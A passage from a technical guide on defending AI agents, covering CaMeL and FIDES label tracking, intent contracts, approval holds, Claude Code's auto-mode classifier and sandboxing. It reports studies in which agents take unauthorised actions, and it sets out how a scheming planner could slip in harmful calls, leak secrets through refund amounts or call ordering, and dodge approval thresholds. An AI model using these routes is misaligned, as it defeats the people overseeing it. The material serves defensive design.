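5. Any value that the program computes from labelled data inherits the labels.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against that tool's rules. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

For the kettle, the program might look like this, with invented function names:

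```python
ticket = read_ticket("4417")
faulty = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Does the customer report a faulty item?",
    ticket.complaint, output=bool)
if faulty:
    issue_refund(ticket="4417", amount_usd=ticket.order_price)
```

| Value | Source on its label |
|---|---|
| `"4417"` | The user's request |
| `ticket.complaint` | The customer |
| `ticket.order_price` | The company's order system |
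| `faulty` | The customer, through the quarantined model |

A rule for `issue_refund` could require the ticket number to come from the user and the amount from the order system. A customer who writes "refund all my earlier purchases" in the complaint cannot insert another call into the program, because the planner finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the ticket.

The customer can still influence whether `faulty` comes out true. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapted the design to agents that operate a computer's screen, calls this branch steering and found that an attacker could choose which of a legitimate plan's existing paths the agent followed. CaMeL marks the refund as dependent on the customer's text because the call sits inside the `if`. The company's rule therefore has to allow that dependence explicitly, or the agent could never refund anyone because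 of a complaint.

### How FIDES works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model sees each result before it chooses the next call. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as a list of permitted readers. Combined data gets labels at least as strict as each source's. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a ticket and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read an order, only Ben and Chloe may read a message based on both.

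The planner's context has a label too. When a tool result would make that label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, or open the variable. If it opens the variable, its context takes on the stricter label, which limits its later calls. *SPA* (2026) contrasts this label on the whole context with CaMeL's labels on individual values.

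FIDES can also record how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among three options about 1.6 bits, while free text has no fixed limit. A company could let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted ticket influence a refund, but not free text, because a single bit is very unlikely to convey a planted instruction.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They excluded attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

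| System | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, label rules on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, label rules on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The rules stopped the attacks with either agent, and FIDES mainly recovered some of the work the rules would otherwise have blocked. FIDES recovered more with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. These tests did not use the restricted answer types, so they provide no evidence about how safe a one-bit exception is.

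CaMeL blocks attacks, but it also leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) re-ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the system completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. On the banking tasks alone, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs with its rules off and 18 with them on. The rules blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Both attack results come from a fixed set of attacks, and Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, showed that such sets often overstate a defence's strength.

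Strict rules make some of the lost work unavoidable. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specifies, which any rule against untrusted payment details must block. Other work is lost because the planner has to commit to a program before seeing any data. If ticket 4417 concerns two orders and the program provides for only one, the agent cannot change the program to handle the second.

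The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add full output schemas to every tool description before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Few MCP servers supply these schemas.

### Where labels get lost

A label protects data only while software is tracking it. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. They asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated this instruction as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and sent the email.

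The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the variables keep their labels when they reach the next agent. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and never with multi-CaMeL. A protocol such as A2A would need a similar split to preserve labels when one company's agent delegates work to another's, and the receiving company would have to trust the sender's labels.

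Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL. In the first, the interpreter updates a variable's label when the program assigns the variable a new value. If a secret causes the program to skip an assignment, the variable can reveal the secret while keeping its public label. Computer scientists described this flaw in other systems in the 1970s. The second leak is in the retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter after a program fails. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about private data, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

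To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to verify its tracking. They guarantee a form of noninterference that still allows a program to leak information by whether it finishes. Their agent tests its program on invented data before running it on real accounts, so error messages from real data never shape the next attempt. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

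Strict tracking also causes label creep. Once an agent has read one private ticket, everything it writes afterwards counts as private, and the rules gradually block more of its work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using random tasks and different arrangements of agents, but no language model. No arrangement prevented label creep completely, but direct links between agents reduced it because labelled data passed through fewer intermediaries. Spreading the work over more agents also helped, although the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

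The alternative is to remove labels that a value does not need. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually flowed into a call and keeps only their labels. It let none of 34 attack calls through under a FIDES-style rule. The tests did not cover a model that deliberately disguised its use of an input, and the estimate would be riskier with such a model.

### If the planner is hostile

Costa and colleagues list the language model among the parts they trust, alongside the user's messages and the tool descriptions. CaMeL likewise relies on the planner to turn the user's request into a suitable program. If the planner is scheming, only some of the guarantees hold.

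A plan cannot be trusted if the planner is hostile. Such a planner can write a program that resolves ticket 4417 and also refunds ticket 4471, and the interpreter will run it. Garby and colleagues paired 16 banking tasks with nine attacks each. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file read that an honest planner would never include, so keeping the planner away from untrusted text generally stopped the attack without any rules. Those pairs are not evidence of safety against a hostile planner, which could put the harmful call in the plan itself.

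The program is still useful because it can be checked. CaMeL's planner has to write it before any tool runs, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that standard code analysis tools can then examine it. For example, trusted software could reject the program above if it mentions any ticket other than 4417. This works only if the tools have specific meanings, because a program that calls `issue_refund` is much easier to check than one that clicks at screen coordinates.

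Trusting values that the planner wrote fails for the same reason. Both systems treat these values as trusted if the planner has read only trusted text, so `"4471"` gets the same label whether the employee asked for that ticket or the planner made it up. A safer interpreter would label every value the planner writes "model". Trusted code could change the label to "user" only after finding the same number in the employee's own words.

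Labels on tool results remain reliable even with a hostile planner, because the interpreter sets them. The customer's complaint is still labeled as the customer's text even if the planner calls it an instruction. But flaws in the tracking matter more, because a hostile planner could write programs to exploit the skipped-assignment leak, which an honest one might only occasionally trigger by accident. A verified interpreter is therefore more valuable against a scheming model than against an outsider.

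Garby and colleagues let their planner grant exceptions that mark untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use, which some legitimate tasks need. The planner decides before it sees outside data, so a customer cannot influence the decision, but a hostile planner could approve an accomplice's account number. When the model cannot be trusted, a person or a fixed rule has to grant each exception.

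Rules enforced at the tools also survive, because the refund server's limits apply to a call no matter who planned it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested such checks by inserting a harmful call after the agent's first legitimate one, regardless of what the model would have done. The checks compared each call with the declared task and earlier calls, to stop combinations such as reading confidential files and then emailing an outsider.

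Data theft on AgentDojo fell to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of task. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. Manipulation, which includes calls that change something to the attacker's advantage, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The share of tasks that agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one of the two settings tested and 13.9 in the other. The design does not validate every argument, so a harmful value in a permitted call can still pass. The test also inserted attacks already in the benchmark, and a planner that knew the rules could look for better ones.

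CaMeL also limits a hostile planner by never showing it the tickets. The planner cannot copy a customer's card number into a search query because it does not know the number. It would have to write a program that moves the number, and the interpreter would track the move. This protection weakens if the same model also plays the quarantined role, as in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Two copies of a scheming model might cooperate, with one writing a harmful branch and the other returning the answer that activates it.

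### Intent Contracts

A design from November 2026 takes the tools away from the planner instead of the data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, let a strong planner read every tool result but allow only a smaller model to write tool calls. They assume that the smaller model tries to follow the user, though it can make mistakes. Each step works as follows:

1. The planner submits a contract. It states a goal in at most 100 words, quotes the user's exact words, and lists the network addresses and file locations the step may use.
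2. Code checks that the quotation is genuine, that the limits are no wider than the configuration allows, and that the goal does not contain a ready-made command.
3. The trusted model compares the goal with the user's messages. It writes one tool call for the part the user authorised, or declines.
4. Code runs the call and returns the output to the planner. The trusted model receives only the size of the output and a code showing whether the call worked.

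In the kettle example, the planner might propose "refund $38 on ticket 4417 for a broken kettle" and quote "sort out ticket 4417". The trusted model could detect a wrong ticket number, such as 4471, by comparing the proposal with the quote, but it could not detect a wrong amount, such as $48, because it has never read the ticket.

Wang and colleagues compared contracts with two forms of review on 96 requests, many of them ambiguous, to cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. GPT-6.1-terra was the planner, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, was the trusted model. In both forms of review, the planner wrote the command and the trusted model could only approve or refuse it. In blind review, the trusted model saw the user's words and the command. In the other form, it also saw the planner's stated goal and a quotation that code had checked.

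| Outcome in 96 runs | Contracts | Blind review | Review that sees the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| All authorised work done, nothing else changed | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Authorised work left unfinished | 76 | 76 | 87 |
| Runs that changed anything | 22 | 20 | 9 |
| Median time per run | 178.8 seconds | 81.9 seconds | 95.5 seconds |

Contracts prevented no more unauthorized actions than blind review did. Review with the stated intent looks much safer, but it acted in fewer than half as many runs. The strong model working alone took unauthorized actions in 15 runs and needed a median of 25.4 seconds, about a seventh of the time contracts took.

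Many runs had stopped because the requests called parts of the system by names the system did not use. When Wang and colleagues explained those names, the agents acted more often, and unauthorized actions rose to 29 under contracts, 25 under blind review and 18 under review with the intent, compared with 14 for the strong model alone. In all four conditions, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything changed a wrong target. The planner had misread which objects a phrase such as "my stale jobs" covered, and the trusted model could not inspect the system to correct the mistake. Telling the trusted model to decline when unsure made no difference.

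Contracts did better than review with the intent when the planner mixed requested and unrequested work. In one test, Wang and colleagues added a harmless extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message but not to the trusted model's. Contracts completed the real task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 under review, and neither carried out the extra request. The trusted model could carry out the authorised part of a step, whereas the reviewer had to refuse the whole command and rely on the planner to submit a narrower one. The researchers wrote these small tasks themselves, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other work.

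Contracts also left a clearer record. Under contracts, the planner's goal named all 56 changed objects in advance, including the wrong ones. Under review, the goals named 2 of 16 and 4 of 54 changed objects, although the commands named many of the others.

All these experiments tested benign over-reach by a cooperative planner. They do not measure how well contracts constrain a hostile planner, which could choose goals that sound authorised and support them with genuine quotations. The structure still gives some protection in that case, because no text written by the planner goes directly to a tool. But the planner has read every tool result, and the objects and amounts it names usually end up in the call, so it can pass information through those choices.

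### The confinement problem

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to let a program use confidential data without letting it leak the data to anyone else. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells his example, in which a customer gives private data to a service program whose owner may see the bill but not the data. The program can hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill, which makes the bill a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it.

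Lampson's problem applies directly to tool calls. A field with *m* permitted values can carry at most log₂ *m* bits per call, so *n* calls can carry

capacity = *n* × log₂ *m*

A field with 16 permitted values carries up to 4 bits, so 64 calls can carry a 256-bit encryption key. Each call can be valid and look ordinary. The receiver only needs to see the values and know how they encode the key.

The support agent's refund amount is a much wider channel. It can be any whole number of cents up to $50, which gives 5,000 possible values, or about 12.3 bits. At that rate, 21 refunds to an accomplice could carry the same key. If the server takes the amount from the order, the model chooses only whether to refund, which is one bit. Similarly, the customer in Lampson's example can compute the bill and let the owner accept or reject it.

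Several measures reduce what a 16-value field can leak:

| Measure | Effect on leaking a 256-bit key | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed vocabulary of four values | 2 bits per call, so 128 calls | The choice among the four |
| A limit of ten calls a day | 40 bits a day, so seven days | Short secrets, within a day |
| The same limit and a new key every day | At most 40 bits of any one key | Facts that do not change daily |
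| A model that never reads the key | Nothing from the key | Anything else the model has read |

Keeping secrets from the model is the strongest of these measures. It is usually easy for credentials, because a broker can add the key after the model has written the call. It is harder for customer data, since the support agent has to read a complaint to decide what to do about it. A company can at least divide the work so that one model reads sensitive records and another fills in the fields that outsiders can see. Any summary passed between the two models can also leak data, so it needs a fixed vocabulary.

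An agent can hide information in the order and timing of its calls, and in whether it makes a call at all, as well as in the fields. If the agent, rather than the harness, chooses the order in which it handles ten tickets, that order alone can carry nearly 22 bits (log₂ 10!). FIDES does not stop these leaks, because its guarantee covers only data that moves directly into a call. Someone who sees the sequence of calls may still infer something from the agent's choices. A similar leak occurs in the other direction when search counts reveal a masked address to the model.

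The leak rarely reaches zero because a useful agent's actions have to depend on what it reads. If the support agent issued the same refunds whatever the tickets said, its refunds would reveal nothing about the tickets, but the company would have no reason to run the agent. Designers can narrow the agent's choice of actions only as far as the task allows.

A small leak can also do great harm. Schroeder de Witt argues that an ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record, but a strategic agent can choose to. It can send the last four digits of a card number in four calls with the 16-value field. One bit can reveal whether a customer has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. Limiting capacity therefore reduces the harm only if the agent is not strategic, the sender and receiver have no shared understanding of what the signal means, or the remaining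 capacity is too small for the most damaging fact.

This argument is theoretical, with no experiments to show that current agents leak data this way, but it does show that a daily allowance of 40 bits protects some secrets better than others. Revealing 40 bits of a 256-bit encryption key leaves 2²¹⁶ possibilities, too many to search. The same allowance could reveal one sensitive yes-or-no fact about each of 40 customers. It is safer to leave such facts out of the records the agent reads, unless its task depends on them.

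## Approving calls before they run

Fixed rules suit calls that a company always allows or always forbids, but some calls should be allowed only in some cases. Suppose the support agent's company sometimes owes a customer more than $50. The finance department raises its refund ceiling to $1,000, and any refund above $50 now becomes a held call, which waits until a support lead decides whether to allow it. The model then submits a call to refund $500 on ticket 4520, for an oven that arrived broken.

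### From hold to decision

Millstone and colleagues set out the conditions for a boundary to release a held call safely. These conditions amount to six steps for the oven refund.

1. **Freeze the call.** The boundary stores a complete copy of the call, including the arguments, the agent's identity and the facts that the rules relied on. Nobody can edit this copy. Without it, the lead could approve a refund on ticket 4520 and the model could switch the ticket before the payment went out.
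2. **Show it through a separate channel.** The lead sees the copy on a page that the agent can neither read nor write. The agent learns only that the call is pending. If the request appeared in the agent's chat window instead, the model could describe the refund as $50.
3. **Authenticate the approver.** The page checks who is deciding and whether the policy lets that person approve this refund. Otherwise anyone with the link could approve it. If the agent can use the lead's browser, a login is not enough, and the page should demand something the agent cannot supply, such as a touch on a hardware key.
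4. **Bind the decision to the call.** The boundary records the decision together with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the frozen copy. Without the digest, an approval for one refund could release another.
5. **Set a deadline.** If the lead has not decided within an hour, the call expires, which counts as a denial. Without a deadline, someone could approve the refund weeks later, after the company had replaced the oven.
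6. **Accept one decision and pay once.** The first final outcome stands, whether it is approval, rejection or expiry. The payment carries a unique key so that the refund server ignores repeats. Otherwise a second click, or a retry after a crash, could pay the customer twice.

One way to compute the digest is

digest = H(server ‖ tool ‖ arguments ‖ agent ‖ facts ‖ policy version ‖ deadline ‖ call number)

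where H is a cryptographic hash and ‖ again means joining the pieces. If anyone changes the amount, the digest changes and the approval no longer fits. The call number distinguishes two refunds that are otherwise identical.

The lead can approve or reject the call but cannot edit it. Even with approval, a refund cannot exceed the finance department's $1,000 limit.

The frozen facts can go out of date while the call waits. For example, a colleague might refund the same oven by hand. The refund server should therefore check the order again just before paying, and refuse if something relevant has changed.

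Millstone and colleagues say their company's production system carries out approved calls, but the prototype they released holds a call for approval and never sends it to the server, even after approval. Its stored copy of the call also leaves out query parameters, headers and facts looked up in advance. Their tests therefore provide no evidence that an approved call goes out once and unchanged.

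The $50 threshold, like other limits on single calls, has to include earlier refunds. Otherwise, the model could avoid the hold by splitting the payment into smaller refunds.

### What the approver should see

Suppose the model summarises its call as "refund for an oven that arrived broken, as the customer requested". This is true, but the company already refunded the oven two days ago. The lead can catch the mistake only if the page shows records that trusted code has looked up, such as the order price, earlier refunds and the card that will receive the money.

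A reviewer who reads only a coding agent's command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is supposed to delete old build files and rebuild a program. Another file in the project determines what the command actually deletes. In one project it removes files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it removes the source code and its history.

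The CAPER system runs a command before anyone approves it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, cuts off the network and records what the command does. It then gives a language model reviewer a short report of the command's output, the files it changed, the connections it attempted and any protected files it read. If the reviewer allows the command, CAPER keeps the result, so the command runs only once. If the reviewer blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

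Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which the user asked for a tool and the tool secretly destroyed a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | None |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
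| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Only the command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

A reviewer that did not see the tools' observed effects could avoid harm only by also blocking most of the harmless tools. With the observed effects, it could tell harmful tools from harmless ones. A weaker reviewer gained less. Seeing the effects reduced the share of harmless twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so a reviewer needs good judgment as well as good evidence.

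The figures in the last row are low partly because every task involved destroying a file that nobody had asked to change. In other settings, the user might want the same deletion, so the reviewer would need to see the request. The tests also did not include an attacker that adapted to CAPER, for example by delaying the harm until a later command.

A company can't undo a bank payment by restoring a snapshot, so the approval page has to calculate the payment's effect before it runs. If a $500 oven order has already been refunded in full, the page could show that a second $500 refund would raise the total refunded to $1,000.

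Designers disagree about whether a reviewer should also see the model's stated reason. Anthropic hides it from the automated reviewer in Claude Code, because a model could argue that the user had "implicitly approved" an action earlier. In Anthropic's tests, showing the reviewer the agent's messages and tool results made it worse at catching over-reach. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) reports that the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does read the agent's messages and can open relevant files.

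Hiding this material makes it harder to know where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names job abc123, Anthropic's reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. A human approver also loses the chance to check the model's stated reason. If the model writes that this is the customer's first refund and the records show otherwise, the false reason is a warning sign. However, in the Intent Contracts experiments by Wang and colleagues, a reviewer that saw the stated goal also refused more legitimate work.

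When a person reviews the call, a reasonable compromise is to show the trusted records first and the model's reason below them, labeled as unverified model output.

### How closely people read

The six steps ensure that the right person decides about the right call, but that person may still decide without reading it. By August, Claude Code's users were accepting 97% of permission prompts, up from the earlier 93%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

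Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session of coding tasks in a test environment, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a prompt to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

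These testers may have been less careful than employees guarding their own company's systems, because they had nothing at stake. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product it was comparing with human review. The fall from 17% to 5% is still hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically. Nearly all of these rules allowed almost any program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

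Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections were probably about taste or technique rather than danger, but the gap suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones.

Anthropic introduced plan approval partly for this reason. But approving a prose plan is weak protection against an untrusted model, which can propose one thing and then call another. Approval binds the model only if trusted software checks each later call against the plan, which is much easier when the plan is a program, as in CaMeL.

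The main lesson for the refund team is to hold few calls for approval. A lead who sees three large refunds a day can open each ticket, but one who sees two hundred will soon approve them without reading. Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of holds rises.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a language model makes most of these decisions. Anthropic released the mode in March 2026 and began making it the default for several subscription plans in August. It became the built-in starting mode on every plan with version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

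The system sorts tool calls into three groups. Calls that only read or search run without review, as do those covered by a user's narrow rules. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because users can inspect and undo them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to a classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the pending one. It checks whether the pending call breaks any of more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs or sending internal data outside. It then decides whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

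The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it would block the call, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, in 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Over-reach allowed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft allowed, in 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

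The second stage removes most of the interruptions but lets more harm through. The test included only 52 cases of over-reach, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

Claude Code asks a person after three refused calls in a row or twenty in a session. This also limits how much a hostile model can learn by trying calls until one passes.

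Anthropic ran the dangerous commands from its tester experiment through auto mode, which blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and allowed six that a person had blocked. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

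Two outside groups ran tests with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions, and none of its attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the classifier had little left to stop. Apollo's test is closer to the case of a scheming model, since the harmful action was already in the session and only the classifier could stop it.

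### When the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many objects they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belong to other people. A fixed rule determines which objects the user authorised the agent to change.

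The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

When the agent could not find the usual command for removing stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect in the test. Auto mode treated these edits as routine coding, which is a gap in the design. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code but a poor one for a file that a live system acts on.

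Auto mode barely improved the overall results. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden objects side by side. Another language model labeled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic's August announcement does not mention the benchmark, and none of the improvements it lists covers edits inside the project. The announcement advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

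Auto mode stopped 89% of the commands in Anthropic's tester experiment but only 19% of the unsafe actions in AmPermBench. The commands in the first test looked dangerous, while many in the second were ordinary commands aimed at the wrong object. A wrongful refund is like those in the second test because it looks the same as a rightful one, and a hostile model would have good reason to choose such calls.

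Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness when the danger was inside a tool. In their hidden-harm tasks, 62.7% of runs under auto mode ended in harm. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER and kept the same models, the figure fell to 6.9%. They ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the actual product may perform differently.

An automated reviewer could still help with the $500 refund by rejecting a suspicious call or sending it to a more senior person, but it should not be able to release a held call by itself.

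### Two people and separate duties

Businesses limited what one dishonest employee could do long before they used AI. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson described how companies divide a purchase among employees. One authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth approves the payment. Several of them would have to conspire to make the company pay for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson wanted computer systems to enforce this separation of duties and to stop anyone who certifies a procedure from carrying it out.

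This scheme treats an agent as one more employee. If the agent proposes a refund, neither the agent nor another copy of the same model should approve it or edit the order record that the approver relies on. For a large refund, the employee who gave the agent the task should not be the only approver.

A second person adds less than it may seem to if both are inattentive. Each of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command with probability 0.864. Two such people working independently would catch it with probability

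1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25

If two reviewers each missed one harmful call in ten, independently of each other, together they would catch 99%. They would probably do worse in practice, because each might rely on the other. Two-person approval therefore works best for rare decisions that both people have time to examine.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on four quantities. It pays for itself if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

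where *q* is the share of held calls that are harmful, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches one, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a review takes three minutes of a $40-an-hour employee's time, or $2, and catches half of the harmful calls. Reviewing $500 refunds is then worthwhile if more than 0.8% of them are wrongful. For $50 refunds, the figure is 8%.

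A second reviewer who catches half of what the first one missed adds only 0.25 to *d*. For the $500 refund, the second review is worth another $2 if more than 1.6% of the calls are wrongful. For an action that could destroy a $1 million database, it is worth the $2 if more than one call in 125,000 is harmful.

*q* is hard to estimate for a possibly hostile model, because the model could behave well for months and then make one very harmful call. Potential loss is therefore a better guide than past behaviour when deciding which calls need approval. The best candidates for two-person approval include deleting backups, changing the bank account that receives supplier payments, giving an agent new credentials and loosening the boundary's own rules.

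### Delaying and undoing

A company can also let a call go ahead but leave time to stop it. The refund server might accept a $50 refund at once and send the money 24 hours later, unless someone cancels. Unlike a held call, a delayed call runs if nobody responds.

Delaying refunds takes less staff attention than holding each one for approval, because staff can review a day's refunds together and notice patterns, such as six payments to the same card. The delay gives no protection if nobody reviews the refunds. Delayed calls also need most of the same safeguards as held calls. The agent must not be able to edit a queued refund, shorten the wait or restore a refund that someone has cancelled.

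The company can let a call run immediately and undo it later, but only if the effects stay within its control. The support system can keep deleted tickets for 30 days and let only a separate account erase them permanently. The company can't take back a customer's address once the agent has sent it to a stranger. A card refund is in between, since recovering the money may depend on the customer's cooperation. Store credit is easier to cancel, at least until the customer spends it.

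Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with YoloFS, which shows an agent the file changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo them. On the 102 hidden-harm tasks, the agent reversed changes in 66 runs, and 33 of the other 36 runs ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the YoloFS runs ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for CAPER. On a broader set of tasks, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval (21.2% against 19.7%), because the agent could not take back a credential it had already sent.

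The agent in the YoloFS runs had no known reason to prevent the damage from being undone. A hostile agent might, so someone else has to control the undo function. Version control likewise protects a project only if the agent cannot rewrite the project's history.

| Method | If nobody responds | Main weakness with a hostile model | Example of a suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for one person | The call expires | A plausible call reaches a tired reviewer | A $500 refund |
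| Hold for two people | The call expires | Each reviewer relies on the other | A new bank account for supplier payments |
| Delay | The call runs | Nobody looks in time | $50 refunds |
| Undo | The change stays | The harm has already left the company's systems | Edits and deletions of tickets |

The company could also combine these methods by delaying every $50 refund, holding any refund that would take a customer's total above $50 in a week, and paying the smaller ones in store credit. The support lead would then see only a few calls a day, and most of the agent's remaining mistakes would be easy to reverse.

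## Sandboxes and network isolation

A support lead can hold or delay a refund only if the agent requests it through a tool call. Many agents can also run code, which can contact a service without going through the tool protocol. Suppose the company gives the support agent a command line to sort a large export of tickets. If the machine running those commands can reach the refund server, a short script could send a payment request directly to the server, bypassing the policy boundary. The server might reject the request because the script lacks the boundary's credential, but the script could then try to connect to the ticket database, an employee's computer or any site on the internet.

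As the `make clean` example showed, reading a command before it runs is a weak defence. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts the program while it runs, limiting which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, these limits hold whatever the model chose to run, even if a command does more than its name suggests.

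An agent needs limits on both files and network connections. Without network limits, it could read a private key and send it out. Without file limits, it could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and use that program's network connection.

### What the agent's code shares with the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and network connections. Programs send it requests called system calls. Linux has more than 300 of these, backed by millions of lines of code in which researchers regularly find flaws.

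**Operating-system rules** restrict which files and connections a program can access while it runs on the user's own machine, and the kernel enforces them. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt, and Linux has a tool called bubblewrap.

**Containers** give a program its own set of files and its own view of the machine's processes and network. On Linux, they use many of the same kernel features as bubblewrap.

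**User-space kernels** put a second kernel between the program and the host kernel. In Google's gVisor, this second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host kernel.

**Small virtual machines** give each workload its own complete kernel and use the processor's virtualisation hardware to isolate it from the host. Amazon built Firecracker to start such machines quickly, and gave them only a few virtual devices so there would be less code to attack.

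| Layer | Shared with the host | What a flaw exposes | Cost |
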